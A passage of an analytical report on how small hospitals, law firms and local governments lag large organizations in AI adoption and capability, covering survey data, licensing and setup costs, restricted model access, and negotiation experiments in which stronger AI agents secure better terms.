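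It is harder to tell whether the gap narrowed, because for 2025 Richwine and colleagues published adjusted gaps, which compare hospitals that are alike in other measured respects, but not the share of each group that used AI. After adjustment, system members were 24 percentage points more likely than independents to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI. Large hospitals were 14 points more likely than small ones to use predictive AI and 9 points more likely to use generative AI. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but did not differ significantly in their use of generative AI. Rural location made no significant difference for either type once other characteristics were held constant.

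Richwine and colleagues see signs of a "potential narrowing" in these results. They have reason to be cautious, because the gaps for the two types of AI did not differ significantly for most characteristics, and a smaller gap for generative than for predictive AI in one year does not establish that either gap is shrinking.

A rough calculation leaves open whether the gap between system members and independent hospitals widened or narrowed from 2024 to 2025. About 71% of hospitals belonged to systems in 2025, and 77% of all hospitals used generative AI. If 95% of system members used it, then about a third of independents did too, and the gap was more than 60 points, far wider than in 2024. If the actual gap was instead the same as the adjusted one, about 82% of system members and 65% of independents used it, and the gap narrowed. The true figures are probably somewhere in between. In either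 case, the share of independents with some form of generative AI was well above the 16% of a year earlier.

### Law firms

Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* reports that 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small law firms use AI for legal work. Clio sells software to law firms, including AI tools, and it announced these figures without giving the sample size or the wording of its question.

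Clio found a much larger difference in what firms gain from AI. Fewer than 33% of solo and small firms said AI had increased their revenue, compared with nearly 60% of the largest firms. Clio attributes this to small firms mostly using general-purpose chatbots, while large ones are more likely to have specialized tools for tasks such as contract review and searching through evidence. Clio sells specialized tools, so it has an interest in that explanation.

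Pricing may matter as much as the tools. A lawyer who bills by the hour and finishes a contract in half the time earns less unless they raise their rate or find more work. In Clio's survey, 86% of solo practitioners and 78% of small firms had not changed their prices in response to AI, compared with 46% of the largest firms. The revenue figures are also based on firms' own judgments of AI's effect, so a large firm that was growing anyway might credit AI with some of the growth.

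Another software seller, 8am, which owns the practice management program MyCase, surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, 69% used generative AI for work, up from 31% in the company's previous report. But only 46% said their firm had adopted general-purpose AI tools, and 34% said it had adopted tools made for legal work. Many respondents therefore seem to use AI without any decision by their firm.

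Among firms with more than 20 lawyers, the share with general-purpose tools was 58%. The gap this suggests is modest but uncertain, because only 5% of respondents, or about 65 people, came from firms of that size, while 45% were solo practitioners. Even if those 65 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 points in either direction. The survey is a reasonable source on small firms but a poor one for comparing them with large firms.

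Bloomberg Law, which sells legal research and news, surveyed more than 700 lawyers in 2026 and found that 83% used AI at work. Its analysis, *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), describes adoption as high even in small firms.

The Census figures are much lower. In July 2026, 37.6% of businesses in professional, scientific and technical services had used AI in the previous two weeks. The figures could all be correct, because the Census asked only about those two weeks and its category includes architects, accountants and many others besides law firms. Still, lawyers who answer a technology company's survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than those who ignore it. None of these figures covers legal aid offices separately.

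### Local governments

The Census survey covers businesses, so it leaves out town governments. The Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025) has figures for English councils. The association, which represents councils, asked their heads of technology to choose the statement that best described their use of AI. When the survey closed in February 2025, the association had results for 104 of 317 councils, but it had carried over about 30 of those from the previous round.

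Almost all of the councils (95%) were using or exploring AI, but they were at very different stages. Of all respondents, 52% said their council was just beginning with AI and 22% said it was developing its capacity. Another 14% said their council was making some use of AI and following good practice, and 7% considered theirs a leader, so the two most advanced groups together made up 21%. Some councils counted as "using or exploring" AI said elsewhere in the survey that they had not deployed any.

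The response rates support the association's warning against treating the results as representative. Responses came from 47% of metropolitan districts, which run all the main services in large urban areas, and 24% of ordinary district councils, which share those services with a county. If councils with little to report were less likely to respond, the survey overestimates use, possibly most for ordinary district councils.

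Even an English district council typically serves about 100,000 people, far more than a town with one clerk. England also has thousands of parish and town councils, some with a single part-time employee, but the association's survey did not include them.

### What "uses AI" leaves out

These surveys mostly measure the adoption gap, not the capability gap. Most firms that use AI still use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. WeWork, using the same Census data, reports that 64.3% of AI-using firms had made no changes to their operations to support it, and only 15.0% had trained existing staff. A firm that uses AI in this limited way may save some time on emails but is unlikely to get better terms from its suppliers.

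Hospitals reported more uses, averaging 9.4 of the 16 on the survey's list. System members reported 1.6 more than independents after adjustment for other characteristics. The two groups differed much more in whether they developed their own tools. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, system members were 43 percentage points more likely than comparable independents to have developed some of it themselves. For generative AI, the difference was 23 points. Richwine and colleagues caution that "self-developed" may often mean adapting a commercial model, for instance by writing better instructions for it. Even so, a hospital that can adapt a model to its own contracts and denials has an advantage over one that uses only what its vendor supplies.

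Some of the uses on the list involve dealing with insurers. In 2025, 45% of hospitals used AI to suggest billing codes from patients' charts, and 30% used it to prepare requests for prior authorization. Richwine and colleagues did not break these figures down by size or affiliation, and their list did not include appeals against denied claims. Determining whether such tools change what insurers pay would require billing data.

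Surveys may also miss AI use at small organizations. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, cites results from the Census survey in which 17.9% of American businesses said the business used AI, but 22.6% said their employees used it for work. The questions covered different periods, two weeks and six months, which accounts for some of the difference. But in a three-person office, it is not obvious whether one person's chatbot subscription counts as use by the business.

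A business that answers "no" may lack a use for AI rather than access to it. Among businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, WeWork reports that 63.3% of the smallest said it did not apply to them, compared with 42.2% of the largest. Some of them are surely right, since a two-person roofing company may have little use for AI. Others may not know what it can do, and it is hard to distinguish these cases with a survey. Separate evidence is needed on cost and staffing, which also hold small institutions back.

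The adoption gap also has to close eventually, whatever happens to the capability gap. In 2024, 96% of the largest hospitals already had predictive AI, so their share could hardly grow, while the share of small hospitals could still rise by 41 points. If every small hospital bought one basic tool, the adoption gap would disappear, even if large hospitals were pulling further ahead in capability.

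These surveys cover the smallest institutions poorly. The Census Bureau surveys only businesses with employees, so it leaves out lawyers who work without staff. Weighting can correct for too few responses from small hospitals, but not for any differences between those that respond and those that don't. A lone office manager has less time for questionnaires than a large organization's technology department, and the managers who do respond may be unusually interested in AI. If so, surveys overstate AI use among the smallest institutions, and the gap between them and large organizations is wider than reported.

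## What AI capability costs a small institution, and what it cannot buy

Surveys count the small institutions that lack AI, but they don't establish why. For some products the reason is price, but a subscription is often the smaller part of the cost. An institution also has to connect the software to its records, check that it works on its own cases, answer legal and security questions, and train people to use it. Much of this work takes about as long for 20 users as for 2,000, so cheaper models alone don't remove the disadvantage of being small. For part of 2026, most institutions also couldn't get access to one model at any price.

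### Licenses and model use

Vaid, Weldon and colleagues (2026), in *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, put the price of commercial ambient scribes at $99 to more than $600 per physician per month. IntuitionLabs' *Suki vs Nuance DAX vs Abridge vs Freed* lists a cheaper one, Freed, which is made for small clinics and starts at $39 a month, and Doximity offers a scribe for free. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, see the free product as a sign that basic transcription is becoming a commodity.

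Some vendors do not sell to small practices. According to *Abridge AI Scribe Review 2026*, a page published by Abridge's competitor Veroscribe, Abridge sells its scribe only to health systems, typically after three to six months of procurement, and charges an estimated $2,500 to $7,200 or more per clinician per year. A two-doctor clinic cannot buy Abridge, but it can buy another product that does the same basic job.

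Legal software costs more per user. Thomson Reuters' *Professional-grade AI for small and solo firms* advertises Westlaw Advantage, which includes an AI agent for legal research, from $256.75 a month. CoCounsel Legal, which adds drafting and document analysis, starts at $551.85 a month. For a firm of five lawyers, CostBench's *CoCounsel by Thomson Reuters vs Clio Pricing (2026)* lists monthly prices from about $1,800 for a basic CoCounsel plan to $3,920 for the full product with nationwide coverage.

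A minimum purchase can exclude a small firm that could afford the price per lawyer. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, doesn't publish its prices. Bind Legal collects reports that range from $1,200 per seat per year to more than $2,000 per user per month, with a reported minimum of 25 seats for 12 months. Harvey has confirmed none of them and called one estimate "wildly off." *Harvey AI Pricing*, a page by Harvey's competitor Spellbook, estimates a minimum of about 20 seats at $1,200 a month, or $288,000 a year. At that rate, a three-lawyer firm would pay $96,000 per lawyer, mostly for unused seats. But the same page puts small firms' minimum spending at $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which conflicts with the $288,000 estimate, so the existence of a minimum is more credible than its size.

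Developers also sell direct use of their models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). If an appeal against a denied claim required the model to read 50,000 tokens of contract and medical records and write a 2,000-token letter, the model's work would cost 30 cents. Even an agent that reread the whole file a hundred times would cost less than $30, while the average denial at Spanish Peaks was worth at least $5,000.

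Paying by use makes budgeting harder. Taylor (2026) warns in *How usage-based AI pricing will change a legal team’s budget* that legal departments could face unexpected bills as vendors move to this kind of pricing. A large firm can absorb a high monthly bill, but a town that has to stay within its annual appropriation may have to ration its use of AI.

### The work around the model

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) draws on a task force of large health systems and AI vendors. It concludes that adopting an administrative technology costs more than buying it. Ochsner Health, one of those systems, expected the introduction of an AI scribe to take four to six weeks in each department and about two years across all its outpatient departments. Its technology staff and the vendor worked with a clinician in each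 department to adapt the note templates. Mass General Brigham tried scribes with 18 physicians, then compared two products among 800 clinicians. Few rural hospitals have enough clinicians to run a test like that.

Training also affects what a license is worth. The institute reports that when a health system makes a scribe widely available, typically 20% to 50% of clinicians take it up. At that rate, an institution that bought every clinician a $1,200 license would pay $2,400 to $6,000 for each one who used it. One health system reached 75% to 80% with customized notes and hands-on training, but that takes staff.

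Dollar figures for setup are scarce. Healthcare Brew's *Rural healthcare crosses fingers for AI investment, reimbursement* quotes an estimate from Folio3, a software developer, of $40,000 for a simple AI tool and more than $100,000 for a fully customized one.

In the Canadian province of Alberta, Vaid and colleagues built a scribe with the provincial health authority, which serves about 5 million people. Running it cost less than $30 per physician per month, excluding staff. Core development took about 13 person-months of engineering, plus weekly meetings with emergency physicians, and one developer has largely maintained the system since. The project had a grant of 1 million Canadian dollars, then worth about US$730,000. That is $365 for each of the roughly 2,000 people who had registered by September 2026, but it would be $29,200 per clinician for a clinic with 25 clinicians. The comparison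 is crude, because a clinic would not need everything that Alberta built and the grant probably did not cover every cost.

The model was easy to replace. The pilot used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the health authority later switched mainly to Anthropic's Claude models by changing the configuration. But physicians still had to copy each note into the patient's record by hand, because the authority did not allow a direct connection. In a survey, they rated note quality lowest of all the items, so the scribe's low running cost doesn't show that it was better value than a commercial one.

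The researchers also released a version that anyone can download and run on a single workstation. As of October 2026, Vaid and colleagues knew of no other organization that was using it on a sustained basis. It is early, but free software does not seem to be enough for an institution with nobody to install and check it.

Coding agents may well make the engineering cheaper. In Alberta, though, the timeline depended mostly on privacy and governance review, not software development. A small hospital faces many of the same questions. When North Country Hospital, a rural hospital in Vermont, was considering an AI scribe in early 2025, its physicians asked whether patients had to consent first, according to the American Hospital Association's *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (2026), a sponsored article. Answering that question takes about as much legal work for five doctors as for 500. *Artificial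 intelligence in rural health care* (Huang, Williams and Helle, 2025) notes that rural facilities have limited access to lawyers, ethics review boards and data governance.

The checking continues after the software is installed. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), a Microsoft-sponsored discussion among hospital leaders, gives several examples. Schneck Medical Center in Indiana retests all its AI tools every year. Essentia Health, a large and mostly rural system, has a governance committee and a separate group that decides whether to go ahead with a tool, and it pilots everything first. At Iowa Specialty Hospital, a small independent, the job falls largely to the cybersecurity team, and the chief executive described the hospital as "at square one" on AI policy.

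### How many clinicians it takes to break even

A simple formula shows why fixed costs matter so much. Let F be the fixed cost of an AI tool per year, g the yearly gain per clinician and p the yearly license price per clinician. Each clinician contributes g − p toward the fixed cost, so the smallest institution that breaks even has this many clinicians:

minimum size = F / (g − p)

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) reports $3,044 in extra yearly revenue per physician, which is used here for g. The license price of $1,200 and the fixed cost F of $200,000 are illustrative. Each clinician then contributes $1,844 a year toward the fixed cost, so the institution needs 109 clinicians to break even. A practice with 25 clinicians has only about $46,000 a year to cover the fixed cost, so it loses money unless F is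 below that.

The table shows the minimum number of clinicians at other costs. The middle column uses Freed's starting price of $39 a month, or $468 a year.

| Fixed cost per year | License $1,200 | License $468 | License free |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 109 | 78 | 66 |
| $50,000 | 28 | 20 | 17 |
| $10,000 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

With a fixed cost of $200,000, even a free license would not help the practice with 25 clinicians, because it would still need 66. Cutting the fixed cost to $10,000 lowers the minimum to six clinicians with no change in the license price. Cheaper models mostly reduce the license price (p), so they do little for the smallest institutions when the fixed cost (F) is high.

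The result depends on how long the setup lasts. If the $200,000 were a single payment for a tool that worked for five years, F would be $40,000 a year and 22 clinicians would be enough. But the institution would need the full $200,000 up front, and about half of rural hospitals are already losing money. It would also have to keep paying for maintenance and yearly retesting.

The gain also varies, and is probably greater for large organizations. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes an academic health system that offset about 40% of the cost of its AI scribe by ending contracts for remote scribes and using fewer in-person ones. A clinic that never had scribes can't offset the cost this way. In law, Spellbook bases its case that Harvey pays for itself on lawyers who bill $700 an hour. A legal aid office doesn't bill its clients, so saved hours let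 it help more people but don't pay for the software.

If extra revenue were the only benefit, a scribe that cost more than about $254 a month would lose money at an institution of any size, because a year's license would cost more than the $3,044 gain. Systems that pay more must expect other benefits, such as keeping doctors who would otherwise leave. A small practice may value those benefits just as much, so the formula is more useful for understanding how size matters than for deciding whether a particular clinic should buy a scribe.

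An institution's counterparty also spreads the cost of an AI system over the cases it handles. In a hypothetical case, an insurer spends $2 million on a system that reviews 20 million claims, and a hospital spends $200,000 on one that reviews 20,000. The insurer pays 10 cents per claim, while the hospital pays $10. The hospital may still recover more than it spends if its claims are large, but the insurer can afford to automate disputes over sums that the hospital has to ignore.

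### Ready-made products and what they leave behind

A vendor can do much of the fixed work once and spread its cost over thousands of customers. LawNext's *Aiming to make AI more easily accessible for smaller law firms* (2026) describes a legal AI product from the company August that lawyers can sign up for by themselves, while many leading products require months of negotiation and setup. August's statement that small firms get the same capabilities as large ones is a sales claim, but removing the setup helps small firms even if the product is somewhat worse.

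A ready-made scribe changes the break-even point in the same way. At $468 a year per clinician and a fixed cost of $10,000, a practice with four clinicians can cover its costs. Some of that $10,000 would go to local work the vendor cannot do, such as deciding how to ask patients for consent. Templates can reduce this work too. Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) takes hospitals through a standard AI policy section by section, with advice for rural ones, so they don't have to write one from scratch.

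The saving can come with a loss of control. Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon gets its electronic health record from a larger institution. Its medical staff president, Aaron Grigg, said in the American Hospital Association discussion that the larger institution sometimes introduces tools without a process for the hospital's input, and must approve some of the tools the hospital wants. Iowa Specialty Hospital has the same kind of arrangement with the University of Iowa, and its chief executive called it a benefit because the university evaluates vendors for the hospital. Both hospitals avoid work they could hardly afford, but a larger organization makes some of their decisions.

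Vendors can create dependence too. Commure offers its scribe free to organizations that use its billing and collections tools, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute. The institute considers it easy to switch scribes, but a small practice would probably find it harder to leave a company that also handles its claims.

### Whether staff or money is the tighter limit

In a survey reported by ICMA, an association of city and county managers, 63% of municipal officials named limited expertise or staffing as a barrier to AI, 52% named legal or ethical uncertainty, 41% named funding, and 35% named old computer systems. The survey covered only 54 officials, and Tyler Technologies, which ran it and sponsored the ICMA article, sells software to governments. The staffing and funding barriers also overlap, since a town with more money could hire someone.

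Among hospitals, money matters but does not explain most of the differences in AI adoption. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) compares 2,784 hospitals that use Epic's record system, so connecting an ambient AI scribe should be similarly difficult for most of them. After adjustment for size, location and other characteristics, 58.0% of the hospitals with the lowest operating margins had adopted a scribe, compared with 67.6% of those with the highest. The difference between for-profit hospitals (28.8%) and nonprofits (70.2%) was far larger, and the for-profits could probably afford the software. The study counted every hospital in a system as an adopter if the system had adopted a scribe, so some of these hospitals may hardly use one.

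Some small governments have found uses for AI that need little money or expertise. Katryna Peart writes for ICMA that Covington, Kentucky, reportedly spent less than $200 to set up a chatbot that answers questions about permits and city services. Lebanon, New Hampshire, a city of about 14,000, has looked for practical uses that need no innovation team or major purchase. Peart also describes a town administrator who receives a 100-page update on state funding and has no analyst to read it. A general chatbot can summarize the update or help draft a grant application, which could bring in money the town would not otherwise have sought.

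These uses are cheap because they avoid most of the fixed cost. The chatbot needs no connection to the town's records, and an employee checks each summary or draft. The $200 covers setup, but not staff time or upkeep. A clerk could also use a chatbot to find unusual clauses in a software contract, which might get the town better terms. But the clerk probably couldn't learn from the chatbot what the vendor charged another town.

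Skipping the review is riskier in a hospital. Grigg said staff were already using AI tools without the hospital's knowledge, and that slow approval would push more of them to do so, which could expose patients' information. Essentia set up a protected internal chatbot in response, which is another fixed cost.

### A model that money could not buy

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 organizations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Under a program called Project Glasswing, the organizations used it to find and repair flaws in their own code. JPMorgan Chase was a named partner, and Reuters reported that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access.

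On June 2, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organizations from over 15 countries to the project. The additions covered industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and health care. Anthropic chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A community bank or a 20-bed hospital could hardly meet that standard, however much it was willing to pay.

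Anthropic restricted the release because the same abilities could help attackers. It said that it didn't have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. It also expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners had limited time to make repairs.

Small institutions benefited indirectly. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organizations rely on, so a small hospital could receive a repair from its software vendor without using the model. Reuters reported that large banks passed on what they learned to smaller ones. In ProSight's *A Call to Action With Mythos in View*, community bank leaders said they would rely on industry groups and the big banks to find problems first. This is a sensible way to protect many institutions quickly, but a flaw in software that only a small bank used would probably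 have to wait.

Small banks would still have been at a disadvantage if they had been allowed to use Mythos Preview. It cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.7, although Anthropic offered credits to cover much of the early use. A Reuters source said smaller banks also lacked the processing power to use it. The security company CrowdStrike, which had access, spent a weekend working out how to use the model before looking for flaws. By June, Anthropic considered checking and repairing flaws a bigger bottleneck than finding them, and small institutions are short of staff for that work too.

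Mythos' advantage may have been narrower than the attention it received suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but found that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Still, Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then.

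The complete exclusion lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), said that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. The release probably closed most of the gap in access for work such as appeals and contracts. It helped less with security work, where the safeguards were most likely to apply, and it did not give institutions the staff to use the model well.

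Paying customers could also lose access. According to a notice from Anthropic, the US government used export controls to order a halt to all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public. An interruption affects large customers too, but large customers are more likely to have a second supplier and staff who can switch to it.

Developers also keep some models for themselves. Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Insurers and large law firms cannot buy those models either, so withholding them widens only the gap between developers and their customers.

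## Experiments that give one side better AI

Lacking the best model hurts a small institution only if better models get their users better terms. Experiments can test this by giving the two sides different models and keeping everything else the same. In most of them, AI agents bargain on behalf of people or simulated firms. A few instead give AI advice to randomly chosen business owners and track their sales.

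### Anthropic's marketplace

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real goods. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

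Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants learned of this difference only after completing a survey. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

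In the mixed markets, people with Opus closed an average of 2.07 more deals than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the mean price, which was $20.05. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

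The price effects are less certain than the difference in the number of deals, because Anthropic randomly assigned the models but not the deals. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 came from searching rather than haggling. The owner gains either way, but searching would help less in a county with one dominant insurer.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

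### Losses that nobody notices

People with the weaker model did not seem to realize they were getting worse deals. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant neither side had an unfair advantage. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

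The preferences are weak evidence by themselves. In a group of 28, at least 20 would have to prefer Opus for a standard test to rule out chance, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. People were also comparing different sets of belongings, and someone who got the snowboard they wanted may not care about overpaying by $2. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, because they were almost identical even though the prices differed.

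People will not pay to end losses they do not notice. In the survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs, but many of them could not have said which model was worth more. A hospital negotiating a rate with an insurer would have the same problem. It sees the rate it got but not the one a better agent would have got, so it has little reason to buy a better agent, and its vendor has little reason to build one. Comparing rates with similar hospitals would help, but the contracts are often confidential.

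Denied claims are easier to notice because the insurer usually states the amount and the reason. Losses are more likely to go unnoticed in rates and contract clauses, which probably also involve more money.

### How much more the stronger model gets

Project Deal compared two models from one company. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 simulated negotiations. In each one, a supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a retailer sells it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high or low. Their agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

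In 480 of the negotiations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced the smaller GPT-5-mini. These mixed pairs always reached a deal and captured 96.8% of the possible joint profit, about the same as pairs of identical models (96.1%). But the mismatch changed how the two sides divided the profit. The table shows the buyer's share.

| | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
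| Seller uses GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, got more as both buyer and seller. Switching to it gained a buyer 10.4 percentage points against the weaker seller but only 2.7 points against the stronger one. GPT-5.2 did well as a seller partly because it took longer to agree.

The hospital contract used earlier to explain Nash's model had a surplus of $2 million a year. If these results carried over and the insurer's agent used GPT-5.2, a hospital whose agent used GPT-5-mini would get $288,000 a year less (14.4% of the surplus) than one whose agent used GPT-5.2. This is only an illustration, but the amount is close to the losses from denials and late payments that Spanish Peaks worries about.

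When the models came from different companies, a model's rank poorly predicted which side would get more of the profit. Liang and Xu matched the three companies' flagship models against each other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7% of the profit as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller, although two copies of it captured 98.7% of the possible joint profit when they bargained with each other. It was good at finding valuable deals but not at getting a large share of the profit from them. Liang and Xu did not match a small model from one company against another company's flagship, so they did not show that a cheap model can beat an expensive one.

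They advise firms to run simulations of a particular pairing of models before letting an agent negotiate. An insurer could do this once and use the results in hundreds of contracts. A town with one clerk might spend more on the simulations than the contract is worth.

Patience affected the split more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly money lost value for each side, as in Rubinstein's model. In negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer got about 67% when it was the patient side and about 26% when the seller was. That gap of roughly 40 points is more than twice the 17-point range in the table.

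An agent can be more patient than its owner, however. When each round of delay actually cost the seller 30%, seven of the nine models earned sellers more if their instructions gave the cost as only 10%. A hospital short of cash could try the same trick. But the experiment gave the other agent the false figure as a fact, while a real insurer could look at the hospital's accounts.

### Which side needs the better model

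In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI agents haggled over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Within one family of models, larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. One possible reason is that only the seller knew the product's wholesale cost.

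A hospital sells care to an insurer, so under this pattern a weak agent would cost it a lot. A town that buys software would lose less from a weak agent, but a vendor with a strong one could still charge it more. The other experiments show a smaller difference between sellers and buyers. In Liang and Xu's table, upgrading the seller's agent moves the split by about 11 points on average, compared with 7 for the buyer's. In Project Deal, the two effects were nearly equal.

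An agent that bargains hard can also lose deals. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but closed too few sales to earn the most overall. A hospital that cannot survive without its main insurer could not risk using an agent like that.

### When one side knows the other's limit

A large organization may also have better data. In theory, an insurer that knew the lowest rate a hospital would accept could offer barely more than that. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation by varying what a supplier agent knew about a purchaser agent. In one version, a unit cost 40 to make and the purchaser would pay at most 120, so a price of 80 would split the gain evenly.

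In this version, a supplier that knew the purchaser's limit captured up to 56% of the gain, which corresponds to a price of about 85. In a second version, with different costs and limits, such a supplier captured up to 68%. Both figures are well below the theoretical prediction.

Smaller advantages had inconsistent effects. A vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry lowered the supplier's share in one version and raised it in the other. In the second version, the two sides almost never agreed when the supplier knew for certain that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other source. Huang and colleagues ran each condition only three times, so some of these results may be due to chance.

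In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit from inside knowledge. They told agents which issues mattered most to the other side. The agents understood these priorities early in the negotiation but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the result.

The agents in both experiments made poor use of what they knew, but small institutions can't count on that continuing. An insurer can already apply ordinary statistics to years of claims to choose a good opening offer, and an agent would only have to defend it.

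### What the user contributes

Small institutions often use AI as an adviser and make the decisions themselves. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a field experiment by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, tested this arrangement with small businesses in Kenya. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers recruited 640 owners in fields such as food, farming and car washing. From May to November 2023, half could use WhatsApp to message an adviser built on GPT-4. The other half received a standard business guide. About 80% of the owners had never used generative AI.

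On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they followed.

Equal access to the same AI therefore widened the gap between these businesses. The HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* concludes that the advantage comes from telling good advice from bad. A struggling clinic could have the same difficulty if an AI system suggested several ways to raise revenue, including leaving an insurer's network. However, results for subgroups are less certain than averages, and the adviser used a model from 2023. A current model would probably give bad advice less often, leaving the owner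 less to sort out.

Training may help users choose how to use AI. In an experiment with 515 startups, founders who learned how other companies organize their work around AI found 44% more uses for it than a comparison group (Nordqvist 2026, *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*). The paper also reports differences in revenue. These were high-growth companies in an accelerator program, so a legal aid office might gain less.

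Using an AI tool that does a specific job takes less judgment than using an AI adviser. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a Chinese shopping platform that built AI tools into the software its merchants already used. Monthly sales rose by 51.6% among smaller merchants who adopted the tools, and the smallest had the largest proportional gains. The researchers matched similar businesses, but merchants chose whether to adopt the tools, so part of the increase could have come from more energetic owners being more likely to adopt them.

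The user's skill still matters when an agent does the bargaining. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) compared the results of people negotiating directly with those of agents negotiating for people who had written their instructions. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's. Who wrote the instructions affected the results as much as the information or code the agents shared did, and often more. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency." Notes from a talk on the paper describe the task as buying and selling cars, and contrast rich instructions with poor ones that only set a minimum or maximum price.

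In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect, and Anthropic tested no other difference in instructions. The two results may be compatible, because Claude interviewed the participants in Project Deal, so they didn't need to know how to write good instructions. If the interviews removed much of the difference in skill, a similar feature could help a town clerk who has never used an agent.

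### How far this is from a real contract

The experiments show that a better model can change prices when the two sides are otherwise equal. A small hospital and a national insurer are unequal in other ways, and their contract is very different from the sale of a used bike. In Project Deal, the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, some told their agents to be nice, and about half the items sold for $12 or less. The firms in Liang and Xu's experiment existed only in the instructions. They had no lawyers or regulators, and neither side had to deal with the other again.

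Rules and lawyers probably limit how much one side can gain from a better model. A state may require an insurer to pay within a certain time, and a lawyer may refuse a clause that an AI agent would accept. A long relationship could also limit the gain, because an insurer that needs the hospital next year may not want to press it too hard. But if each year's negotiation starts from the previous year's rate, a small loss could last for many years.

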